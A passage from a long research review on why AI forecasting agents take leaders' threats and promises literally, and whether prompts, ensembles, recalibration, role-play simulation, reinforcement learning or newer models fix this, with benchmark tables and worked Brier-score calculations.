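One possibility is that the games make incentives obvious. The prompt lists everyone's payoffs and instructs the model to maximise its own, whereas a forecasting agent has to find out what a union, for example, wants. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini treated its own announcement differently from the other players', even though both were in the same prompt with the same payoffs.

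Whether the model is speaking or listening may matter more. A speaker only has to notice that it can change its mind, while a listener has to work out that the speaker can do so, decide what the speaker would gain, and then choose its own response. Sobotka and colleagues found that added steps of inference like these reduce accuracy, with the larger models identifying an opponent's type more than 75% of the time when this took one step but less than 65% when it took two. The used-car and insurance games also suggest that speaking and listening are different skills. None of these experiments asked the same model to issue a threat in a dispute and then forecast the outcome of that dispute as an outsider.

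Context length is another possible explanation. The fishing prompt is only a few lines, and Wu and colleagues found signs of weaker vigilance in longer transcripts. Sobotka and colleagues found that even with short prompts, the models' internal beliefs drifted away from Bayes' rule as a game went on. By the third turn of poker, the correlation between their belief revisions and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value. An agent that reads one report after another might drift similarly, but nobody has tested this by varying the number of articles on a forecasting question.

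Training might also teach models to trust what they read. Developers want a model to report a document accurately without adding to it, and a model with that habit might repeat "the union will strike" from an article in its forecast. None of these experiments tests this idea. Sobotka and colleagues found similar failures in versions of their models without instruction training, so instruction training probably did not cause the gap between belief and action. But their games contained no documents to report. A direct test would give versions of a model with and without instruction training the same news articles about a threatened strike and compare how much the threat changed each one's forecast.

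## Prompts that tell the forecaster to consider incentives

The simplest way to keep an agent from taking leaders' statements literally would be to change its instructions. FutureSearch already had a forecasting prompt that mentions incentives, and Liptay and colleagues tested it on BTF-2. The prompt improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts when Gemini was given the research, but made no difference to Opus 4.6's forecasts when Opus did its own research.

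### What the prompt contains

The prompt comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the 1,499 questions behind BTF-2. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster applying for a job and gives it about a dozen tips.

One tip is to think about the "incentives and power of any influential people involved". Its example, that Vladimir Putin can dictate Russia's military or diplomatic response single-handedly, illustrates power but not incentives. A model that followed the example would work out who can make the decision, but not what that person wants or whether a public statement is sincere.

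None of the tips is specifically about official statements. Under the closest one, the model should be more sceptical that an event will happen on schedule if 80% of the expected time has passed without news. In a similar prompt, which Bosse and colleagues used to check whether questions were trivial, the examples are Elon Musk promising robotaxis within a year and Donald Trump promising a deal within 90 days. The published forecasting prompt includes the words "Some examples" but not the examples themselves. Even with them, this tip treats a promise as a schedule that may slip. It would not have helped with the Nigerian union president's threat, which was only about a week old and was part of a negotiation.

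Like the prompt for Metaculus's bots, this one tells the model to put extra weight on the status quo, especially when people or organisations have to agree. This favours the right answer on the Nigerian question, no new strike, but the wrong one on the Brazilian bill, where it conflicts with the tip about incentives and the model has to decide which matters more. A reminder about the status quo can also reinforce a bias the model already has. In *SocietyBench* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, the models' main failure was to assume that recent events would continue.

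Before answering, the model has to state the time left, the status quo, its forecasts for longer or shorter periods, the reasons for No and for Yes, and whether it would accept a bet on either side. As in Metaculus's prompt, none of these items concerns anyone's motives.

### The effect on BTF-2

| Model and source of research | Brier score, simple prompt | Brier score, prompt with tips |
|---|---|---|
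| Gemini 3.1 Pro, research supplied | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| Opus 4.6, own research | 0.131 | 0.131 |

In the Gemini comparison, Liptay and colleagues changed only the prompt and kept the model, questions and research summaries the same. The improvement of 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.018) is unlikely to be due to chance. But because the prompt added all the tips at once, the result does not show which of them helped.

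The tips could have helped by lowering Gemini's probabilities overall, without changing how it read any leader. When Bosse and colleagues ran five combinations of models on the original questions, the average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. If a forecaster's probabilities are too high by b on average, subtracting b from all of them improves the Brier score by b². Correcting an average excess of 11 percentage points would therefore improve the score by 0.11², or about 0.012, as much as the whole prompt did. The tip about the status quo might have had this effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the models that Bosse and colleagues tested had the tips and still gave Yes too high a probability on average, which is some evidence against this explanation.

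The Gemini comparison also doesn't measure whether the tip about incentives changes the research. GPT-5 already had the tip in its instructions when it gathered the research summaries, and Gemini received the same summaries with both prompts. If the tip led GPT-5 to look for motives, both scores benefited. The comparison therefore can't show whether the tip would have prompted Opus to search for a motive in the first Brazilian run, where it never did.

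The Opus comparison allows for that, because an agent doing its own research could use the tips both to search and to judge the evidence. Its score with the tips was the same to three decimal places. However, correcting five literal readings would improve the score by only about 0.0015, too small a change to detect on BTF-2. The prompt could have corrected all of them, corrected none, or improved some forecasts and worsened others by the same amount. Liptay and colleagues do not report Opus's forecasts with the tips on the Nigerian and Brazilian questions, which would be more informative than the average score.

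Because the two comparisons involve different models, they can't show whether the tips help when research is supplied or whether they help Gemini in particular. For the prompt with tips, Liptay and colleagues publish only the best model's score with each source of research. Gemini scored 0.143 with the simple prompt when it did its own research. With the tips, it could have improved to nearly 0.131 and its score would still not have been published.

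### Asking for a list of motives

FutureSearch suggests that people who want a chatbot's help with a negotiation ask it to list what everyone involved is trying to accomplish, then tell it about any motive it missed. FutureSearch says the model will then take that motive into account.

FutureSearch reports no test of this advice, and nobody else seems to have tested it on forecasting questions. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who added a sentence about intentions and incentives to their prompts about sponsored videos. The added sentence helped only modestly.

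FutureSearch's own cases give some reason to doubt this advice. In the second Brazilian run, Opus found the climate summit and identified why the government would want the bill passed, but still forecast 35%. On Venezuela, according to FutureSearch, Opus acknowledged that "escalation itself creates pressure for diplomatic engagement" and then gave contact a 10% chance. In both cases, a user checking a list of motives would have found the important one already there. The advice also requires a user who knows the situation well enough to notice a missing motive, which an agent working through hundreds of questions doesn't have.

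Some developers now build a similar step into the prompt. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tells the model to split the question into parts and set out "the actors and their incentives" for each. The model must also label each piece of evidence as an established fact, a plausible inference or a guess. These labels could help with threats, because it is an established fact that the union's president threatened a strike but only an inference that the union would go on strike. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of either instruction separately.

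A model may also write the list without using it in its forecast. Liptay and colleagues caution that telling an agent to pay more attention to a factor does not ensure that it will. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) supports this caution with an experiment on a model called EF-8B. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the articles attached to 354 questions and recorded how much the forecast and the written reasoning changed. Across 1,303 removals, the two changes were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.215). A rationale that discusses incentives at length is therefore poor evidence that incentives affected the probability. Researchers could adapt this method by deleting a motive from the agent's notes and checking whether its forecast changes.

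### Other attempts to improve forecasts by prompting

In the broadest test of forecasting prompts, most made little difference. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 additions to a minimal prompt, using four models and 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. The models could not search for news.

| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
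|---|---|
| Estimate how often the event would occur in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Carry out a pre-mortem | −0.008 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the two harmful effects in the table were statistically significant. In a simpler analysis, the benefits of the two prompts about base rates and of one called "step-back" were also significant.

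Asking for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts less accurate. Bayes' rule is the right way to assess a threat, but a model without sources has to invent the rates that the rule requires. The prompt also made forecasts more extreme, moving their average distance from 50% to 19.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 with the minimal prompt. Overconfidence probably explains only part of the lost accuracy, because asking for step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts more extreme but did not make them less accurate.

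In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried longer prompts, including combinations of the most promising ones from the first study. None of the prompts significantly improved forecasts in the main analysis. One prompt written by superforecasters, which has the model estimate odds under various conditions, made forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023.

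None of the 37 additions focused on the motives of the people in the question. The study's "incentives" category consists of prompts meant to motivate the model, for example by offering it a tip. Many of the questions also concerned topics such as temperatures and interest rates, where there may be no leader to misread. The study gives a reason to expect little from prompting in general, but it does not test the remedy the audit suggests.

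Earlier results were also discouraging. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that a single basic prompt beat every more elaborate strategy tested, including splitting up the question, examining base rates and considering the factors behind each outcome. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models did worse when they had to present the forecast as a story, even when they were given the same news articles.

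Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect accuracy as much as the strategy it describes. The five plain prompts tried in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) had Brier scores from 0.246 to 0.279, a range almost three times as large as Gemini's gain on BTF-2. A test of whether considering incentives helps should therefore include several wordings.

Checks that the agent can't skip may work better than tips. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a scaffold that builds a forecast from a base probability and a series of adjustments. Removing its check on whether the adjustments were independent worsened its score from 0.0764 to 0.0824. Such a check could help with leaders' statements if it stops an agent from counting ten reports of one threat as ten pieces of evidence, but the study did not test that.

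### Thinking about roles and acting them out

People trying to predict an opponent's decision are often told to put themselves in the opponent's shoes, which is much like telling a model to consider incentives. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested this advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduates, whom they treated as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how the parties would see the situation and then forecast the parties' decisions.

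The experts were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. With 107 forecasts, the students' figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so role thinking could have helped somewhat. But when groups of students acted out the roles of the people in the conflict, they reached the real decision 60% of the time.

The earlier *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) covered eight conflicts. Green disguised the names of the parties and excluded anyone who recognised the case. Participants chose the most likely decision from a list.

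| Conflict | Guessing | Students using their own judgment | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest against the government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Average of all eight | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

In the Euphrates dispute, Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and both countries had moved troops to the border. They did not go to war. Only about half of the students who judged the case alone predicted that outcome, but nine of the ten role-playing groups reached it.

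The game theorists with more than five years' experience were right less often than those with less experience (29% against 38%). Game theorists who spent at least 40 minutes on a forecast did no better than those who spent less time.

Acting out a conflict probably works better than thinking it through alone because the outcome depends on a series of replies. Someone thinking alone has to guess how the government will answer the union, then how the union will answer the government, and an early mistake affects every later guess. In a simulation, the other players supply the replies. A list of incentives gives a forecasting agent the starting positions but none of the replies, so these results suggest it would help only a little. Developers can also have models play the parties, though that requires a new scaffold, not just a new prompt.

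The evidence comes from only eight or nine conflicts, some with just ten simulations, and Green wrote the new case descriptions himself. Participants also chose one decision instead of giving probabilities. A language model trained on accounts of thousands of disputes might gain more or less than a student does from thinking about roles.

### The cost of too much distrust

A developer who has read about the failures the audit found might simply tell the agent not to trust leaders' statements. Suppose an agent gives every announced action an 85% chance, and this instruction lowers the figure to 55%. The effect on its expected Brier score depends on what share of their announcements the speakers carry out.

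| Share of announcements carried out | Score at 85% | Score at 55% | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.128 | 0.218 | 0.09 worse |
| 70% | 0.233 | 0.233 | None |
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.278 | 0.27 better |

The instruction would greatly improve forecasts of Trump's tariff threats, about 25% of which he had carried out by January 2026. It would worsen forecasts about speakers who are as reliable as British governing parties are over a full term. If one benchmark question in ten depended on an announcement and speakers carried out 85% of them, the instruction would worsen the agent's overall score by 0.009, six times the estimated gain from correcting five literal readings.

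Distrusting announced plans might improve a forecaster's accuracy on BTF-2. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced intention within three months almost always resolved No. They give no count, and they attribute the pattern to slow procedures rather than bluffing. A developer who tuned a prompt on these questions could end up with an agent that doubts everything officials announce, even though the pattern has little to do with whether officials are sincere.

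Distrusting a leader's refusal raises the forecast of change. Suppose leaders abandon 10% of their refusals before the deadline, and the instruction leads an agent to raise its forecast of each reversal from 10% to 30%. Its expected score on those questions worsens by 0.2², or 0.04. On a benchmark with both plans and refusals, the instruction could therefore improve one group of forecasts, worsen the other, and leave the average score unchanged.

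A more careful instruction would have the agent estimate how often speakers in this position follow through, and what this speaker would lose by backing down. These estimates could raise or lower the forecast. The results on base-rate prompts weakly support this approach.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

A useful test would compare positions that leaders kept with similar ones they abandoned. Researchers would match each abandoned threat, refusal or promise with a kept one of the same type that had a similar speaker, equally firm wording and about the same time until the deadline. The people judging similarity should not know the outcomes.

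The agent would forecast every question with the simple prompt, then with a request to list each party's incentives, and then with a blanket warning about leaders' statements. It would also need to forecast them with an irrelevant instruction of the same length, to measure the effect of extra text alone.

The main measure would be the gap between the agent's average forecast of follow-through for positions that leaders kept and its average for positions they abandoned. Suppose the averages are 80% and 70% with the simple prompt. If the warning lowers them to 55% and 45%, the agent forecasts less follow-through overall, but the gap is still 10 points, so it is no better at telling the two groups apart. If the request to consider incentives changes them to 78% and 50%, the gap grows to 28 points, so the agent is better at telling them apart.

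The Brier score would be misleading here, because the matched sets contain as many abandoned positions as kept ones. If every forecast equalled its group's average, the warning would improve the score from 0.265 to 0.203 just by moving forecasts towards 50%. So researchers would need a second set, containing every question on which a leader had taken a position, to test whether a prompt helps when leaders follow through as often as they really do.

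The matched sets do not need to be large. If a prompt's effect varies across questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 35 kept and 35 abandoned positions would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the gap. The audit's published examples of literal reading could not serve as the test, because the speaker dropped or softened the position in all of them. Any prompt that made the agent more suspicious would look like an improvement on those questions.

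## Ensembles, added research steps and newer models

Developers can also improve forecasts by running an agent several times, adding research steps, or using a newer model. FutureSearch's reference forecaster combines repeated runs with extra steps and did much better than Opus 4.6 on the Nigerian strike and the Brazilian bill. But FutureSearch keeps most of the system private, so outsiders can't tell which part produced the better answers.

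### What FutureSearch has published

Liptay and colleagues list five ways to improve accuracy: averaging several runs of the same agent, showing the agent forecasts of related questions, adjusting its probabilities to match its past record, first asking the question with a longer time horizon, and correcting biases found in its rationales. They do not report how much each method helped or which biases the system looks for, so it is unclear whether these include taking leaders' statements literally.

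| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference forecaster | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 | $1.68 |
| Mean of four agents | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.081 | $1.64 (sum of the four) |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 | $0.24 |

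These scores cover the 1,367 questions that all the systems completed. Calibration error measures how far the probabilities are from the frequencies with which events happen. Refinement measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The Brier score is approximately

calibration error − refinement + 0.198,

where 0.198 is what a forecaster would score by giving the benchmark's overall share of Yes outcomes every time.

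The reference forecaster and the mean of four ordinary agents cost about the same and have the same refinement, meaning that across the whole benchmark they were equally good at telling which events would happen. The reference forecaster's lead therefore comes almost entirely from better calibration. It could still have been better at telling which events would happen on the few questions that depended on a leader's statement.

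Recalibration improves a score without adding insight into a dispute. If the events an agent rates at 70% have happened only 60% of the time, the software changes its future 70% forecasts to 60%. Liptay and colleagues describe the single agents' calibration curves as sagging, which suggests that events happened less often than the agents forecast. Correcting for this would have lowered Opus's 72% on the Nigerian strike, where the answer was No, but also its 30% on the Brazilian bill, where the answer was Yes. The adjustment is the same for every 72% forecast, whether or not the threat behind it is sincere.

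Asking about a longer period first could help more with threats. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a union will start a new strike within a year. If the strike is equally likely to start at any time, the chance that it starts within 11 weeks is

1 − 0.4^(11/52) ≈ 18%.

A union that has just threatened to strike is more likely to do it soon, so 18% is probably too low. But an agent that started from an estimate for the whole year would have to explain why most of the risk was in the next 11 weeks. The reference forecaster doubted the Nigerian strike partly because of a likely grace period and the Christmas holidays, which are both reasons about timing. They are consistent with this method, but the forecaster may not have used it.

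### Why averaging cannot remove a shared error

Averaging helps when runs make different mistakes. For two forecasts p₁ and p₂, the Brier score of their mean is

average of the two scores − ((p₁ − p₂)/2)².

The gain from averaging depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. According to FutureSearch, the four-agent mean in the table combines two Opus runs with one run each of Gemini and GPT-5.4. The four agents' scores average 0.138, while the mean forecast scores 0.125. The difference implies that the individual forecasts typically lay 11 or 12 percentage points from their mean.

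On the Nigerian strike, the two Opus runs gave 72% and 75%. Their mean of 73.5% scores 0.540, which is only 0.0002 better than the average of the two runs' scores and worse than the 72% run alone. More Opus runs would probably have given similar numbers. On the 89 hard questions where all eight Opus runs fell on the wrong side of 50%, any average of those runs would too.

Adding other models helps if they don't share the error, but a plain average limits how much they can help. Even if Gemini and GPT-5.4 had both given the Nigerian strike a 0% chance, averaging their forecasts with the two Opus runs would have produced 37%. If both had given the Brazilian bill a 100% chance of passing, the average would have been 66%. The reference forecaster gave 30% and 70%, so it must have had better runs than these or corrected them in some other way.

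The audit probably makes averaging look less useful against literal reading than it is, because Liptay and colleagues kept an error only if both runs made it. Suppose Opus takes a threat literally in one run and forecasts a 75% chance that it will be carried out, then recognises the bluff in another run and forecasts 30%. If the threat isn't carried out, the mean forecast gets a Brier score of 0.28, against an average of 0.33 for the two runs. The audit would have excluded this case, so it can't show how often averaging would help.

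### Forecasts that agree with each other

FutureSearch has since described in more detail how it uses related questions. After the agents finish their research, another step compares their answers with forecasts on those questions. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives an example in which an agent forecasts an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. Both forecasts are mathematically possible, but together they imply that if Russia did invade, Austria would almost certainly be the target. The software would raise the first forecast a little and lower the second a lot.

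FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* reports testing this step with nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. Every agent's Brier score improved, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Most questions have no related ones to compare with. On the questions where the step changed something, the average gain was about 0.0048.

A consistency check might catch some cases where an agent takes a leader's statement literally. If an agent gives a 72% chance of a strike and a 65% chance that the union will sign a deal in the same weeks without striking, at least one number must be wrong. But an agent that believed the union's president on both questions would give a low chance of a deal, so the two forecasts would agree and the check wouldn't reveal the error.

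FutureSearch argues that a good agent's forecasts are unlikely to be consistent with each other but wrong, because each would have to be defensible alone and all would have to err in the same direction. Trusting one speaker could easily make them err that way. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited interview from mid-2026, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, describes a similar failure. After the US government imposed an export control on Anthropic's model Claude Fable, he used FutureSearch's agents to build a picture of the dispute from 33 smaller forecasts. Nearly all of them assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but everyone regained it at the same time. Schwarz suspects his scenarios shared a mistake, though he hasn't found it and says he may have been unlucky.

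### What the better forecaster writes about

Liptay and colleagues also compared the forecasters' written reasoning using CHAMPS KNOW, a ten-part checklist from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on human forecasters. In a randomised trial, training people in these principles improved their accuracy by 6 to 12%. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each rationale and ranked the ten items by prominence. The table shows how often five of the items ranked in the top three.

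| Item | Reference forecaster | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and procedures | 63.1% | 50.7% | 57.6% | 55.7% |
| The main power holders | 43.2% | 33.6% | 37.4% | 16.4% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |
| Pre-mortem, or how the forecast could fail | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

If we leave out hunting for information, power holders take almost the same share of the remaining top-three places for Opus (16.3%) and the reference forecaster (16.5%), so attention to power holders may not explain why the reference forecaster misread fewer leaders. The reference forecaster seems to pay more attention to them when that item is included, but each rationale has only three places, so one item can rise just because another falls. Hunting for information took up far more of Opus's places,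 and the human experts considered the comparison on that item unrealistic. Even without it, pre-mortems take about three times as large a share for the reference forecaster (14.4% against 4.6%).

The format of the rationales may explain much of that remaining gap. The reference forecaster has to set out the strongest arguments for Yes and for No, while the other agents can write what they like. Any agent that had to list these arguments would look more aware of how it might be wrong. FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* gives one of the reference forecaster's lists as an example of a pre-mortem. The forecaster had put the chance of Congress passing a stopgap funding law at 84%, and its first argument for No was a government shutdown lasting through December.

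FutureSearch says it doesn't know whether these habits cause better forecasts. Opus named three reasons why the Nigerian strike might not happen and still put its probability at 72%. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked models to carry out a pre-mortem, accuracy did not improve significantly.

Attention to power holders is also a poor measure of scepticism towards them. A rationale that quoted a union president at length and uncritically could score well on that item. Gemini's rationales gave power holders more prominence than Opus's did, but its forecasts were less accurate.

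### Splitting a question into parts

Another approach is to answer several smaller questions before the main one. Bosse and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from the set behind BTF-2. An agent wrote three to five subquestions for each, and GPT-5 researched them and forecast the answers. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using both this material and the original research. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

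The method did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions, which is suggestive but just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The agents also researched the subquestions on 23 October, two days after the main questions. In those two days, the union in the Nigerian question decided to suspend its warning strike. Bosse and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from fresher news and how much from more research.

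As with the reference forecaster, the gain came from calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement also fell from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra questions made Gemini's probabilities more realistic overall, but Gemini became, if anything, slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Both measures are noisy with only 500 questions.

For a threat, the useful split is between the other side's response and the speaker's reaction to it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the government will improve its offer, a 10% chance of a strike if it does, and a 60% chance of a strike if it doesn't. The forecast is then

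0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 30%.

A literal reader skips the first step and forecasts 60%. An agent with the right subquestions would have to consider the offer, but it could still be wrong if it accepts the government's claim that no more money is available.

FutureSearch now sells a tool that estimates how people will respond to different choices. In an example from the tool's documentation, *Forecast*, it gives a house seller a 48% chance of accepting $566,000 with a 90-day settlement and a 66% chance of accepting $571,000 with a 30-day settlement. A user could also ask how a union would respond to several pay offers. By default, the tool estimates only the effects of an offer and leaves out what the decision to make it would reveal. That suits a government choosing an offer. An outside forecaster also needs to know what the offer reveals, because a government that suddenly offers more may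 have learned that a strike is close.

### Changing the software around the model

The same model can forecast better or worse depending on the software that runs it. FutureSearch ran the same models, prompts and questions in its own agent software and in the kits that model developers supply, using an earlier version of its newest benchmark, BTF-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better in its developer's kit, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at high effort and scored 0.007 worse at maximum effort.

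At maximum effort, the developer's kit gave the better forecast on 51% of the questions, but it lost overall because its worst misses were larger, especially on questions 60 days from their deadline. Literal reading also produces occasional large misses, so it would be worth checking whether any of these involved a leader's statement. FutureSearch attributes differences between the kits to ordinary causes such as turn limits.

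The effect can be much larger on other tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on a general test of research and problem-solving. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Fixing a habit such as taking leaders' statements literally may therefore require different scaffolds for different models.

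### Simulating the people in a dispute

Green's experiments suggest that acting out a conflict predicts its outcome better than thinking about the parties' motives. Language models can now play the parties, but nobody seems to have scored such simulations as forecasts of real disputes.

The existing studies make other comparisons. *PoliticalSim* (2026) has agents play voters, legislators, officials and interest groups, and checks whether they behave as political science predicts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models' choices with those of American MBA students who played the same roles in four exercises. Groups of students represented countries or international organisations and chose one economic, one security and one political action in each of two rounds. A model could match the students closely and still be wrong about what the real governments would do.

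Simulated leaders might also bluff too much. In Shi and colleagues' games, models broke more than half of the promises assigned to them, so a model playing a union president might drop its threats more readily than a real president, who has to answer to the union's members. A developer would need to test the simulated parties on past disputes before relying on their decisions.

In the mid-2026 interview, Schwarz says that having AI agents bet against each other in markets is a very inefficient way to forecast. He says people need the prospect of profit to do the research, while an AI will do it when asked. That objection doesn't apply to simulated negotiations, where the agents play the parties instead of betting on the outcome.

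### Training models on what happened

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast. The model answers many questions whose outcomes are known, and training strengthens the reasoning that earned better scores. If the reward is based on the Brier score, the model does best when the probability it gives each kind of threat matches how often such threats are carried out. With enough examples, it could learn to discount threats without anyone telling it to consider motives.

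Whether a model learns to discount leaders' statements by the right amount depends on its training questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on questions that software generated from daily news, and they describe a careful process for selecting the questions. Without careful selection, the bias in news coverage that Paleka and colleagues warned about could teach a model to believe threats even more.

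A single outcome is also a noisy training signal. If a strike has a 30% chance and happens, training rewards the model for having been confident that it would. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) argues for training on the prices of heavily traded prediction markets instead, and reports that models learn better from them. On a question about a threat, a price of 30% shows the model how far traders discount the threat. But the model would also learn the traders' mistakes, and many disputes have no market.

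Small trained models can now compete with much larger ones. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The test had only 265 questions, so the difference in score means little. Training most improved the model's calibration and how often it submitted a forecast at all. The model might have learned to give more sensible probabilities without getting any better at understanding people.

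*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) surveys this research and notes that one model trained on tens of thousands of news-based questions remains untested in tournaments with expert forecasters. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents by reinforcement learning, compares the model's score with the crowd's on the same date. This measure would help with questions about threats because it can show whether the model adds any information to the crowd's forecast. None of these studies seems to report separate results for questions that depend on a leader's statement.

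### Newer models on BTF-3

Models have improved a good deal since the audit. FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* reports results on 2,386 questions (2,015 yes-or-no and 371 numeric) asked as of late April and May 2026. Lower scores are better, and the pooled score combines both kinds of question, so it isn't directly comparable with BTF-2 scores.

| Forecaster | Pooled score | Yes-or-no questions only |
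|---|---|---|
| Reference forecaster | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 | 0.116 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low effort) | 0.135 | 0.137 |

Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about as much as the reference forecaster had beaten Opus 4.6 on BTF-2. A newer model alone can therefore improve forecasts about as much as all of FutureSearch's additions did in the spring. The reference forecaster still leads Opus 5 by 0.005 on the exact figures, but it now includes runs of Opus 5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, leaves the reference forecaster out of its BTF-3 chart because it is an ensemble.

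Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, so FutureSearch checked whether that data had leaked any outcomes and found no sign that it had. Opus 5 failed all five questions about sports and other events from May, and its advantage was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended. FutureSearch could not rule out that more recent news in the training data helped Opus 5 search better.

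In the same checks, FutureSearch found that most of Opus 5's largest wins were sceptical "no" forecasts on questions with deadlines. Opus 4.6's forecast on the Nigerian strike lacked this scepticism, so newer models may give less weight to announced plans.

But a model could get these questions right just by predicting that institutions will be slow, without accounting for anyone's motives. A model that had learned only to predict missed deadlines would do better on the Nigerian strike and worse on the Brazilian bill, which passed in time. FutureSearch was also looking for leaked answers, and doesn't describe the questions on which Opus 5 lost by the most. If those included leaders who acted sooner than expected, the model may have replaced one error with another.

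Nobody seems to have audited a newer model for taking leaders' statements literally. Overall scores can't replace an audit, because correcting a handful of literal readings would barely change the scores. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 could exist even if both models interpret leaders' statements the same way.

Schwarz said in mid-2026 that "frontier models still struggle to model human dynamics" as well as an expert or a better-scaffolded forecaster can. This is weaker evidence about newer models than it sounds, because he was summarising the April audit of Opus 4.6, and his example, a bill that a president needed before a conference, closely resembles the Brazilian case. He also said that more than 80% of forecasting is research and reasoning about the present, which for him includes politicians' motives. But the second Brazilian run suggests that finding the motive isn't always enough.

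Researchers can't fairly repeat the audit on its original questions, because the data used to train models in 2026 may include what happened in Nigeria and Brazil. They could instead use BTF-3, which FutureSearch has also released.
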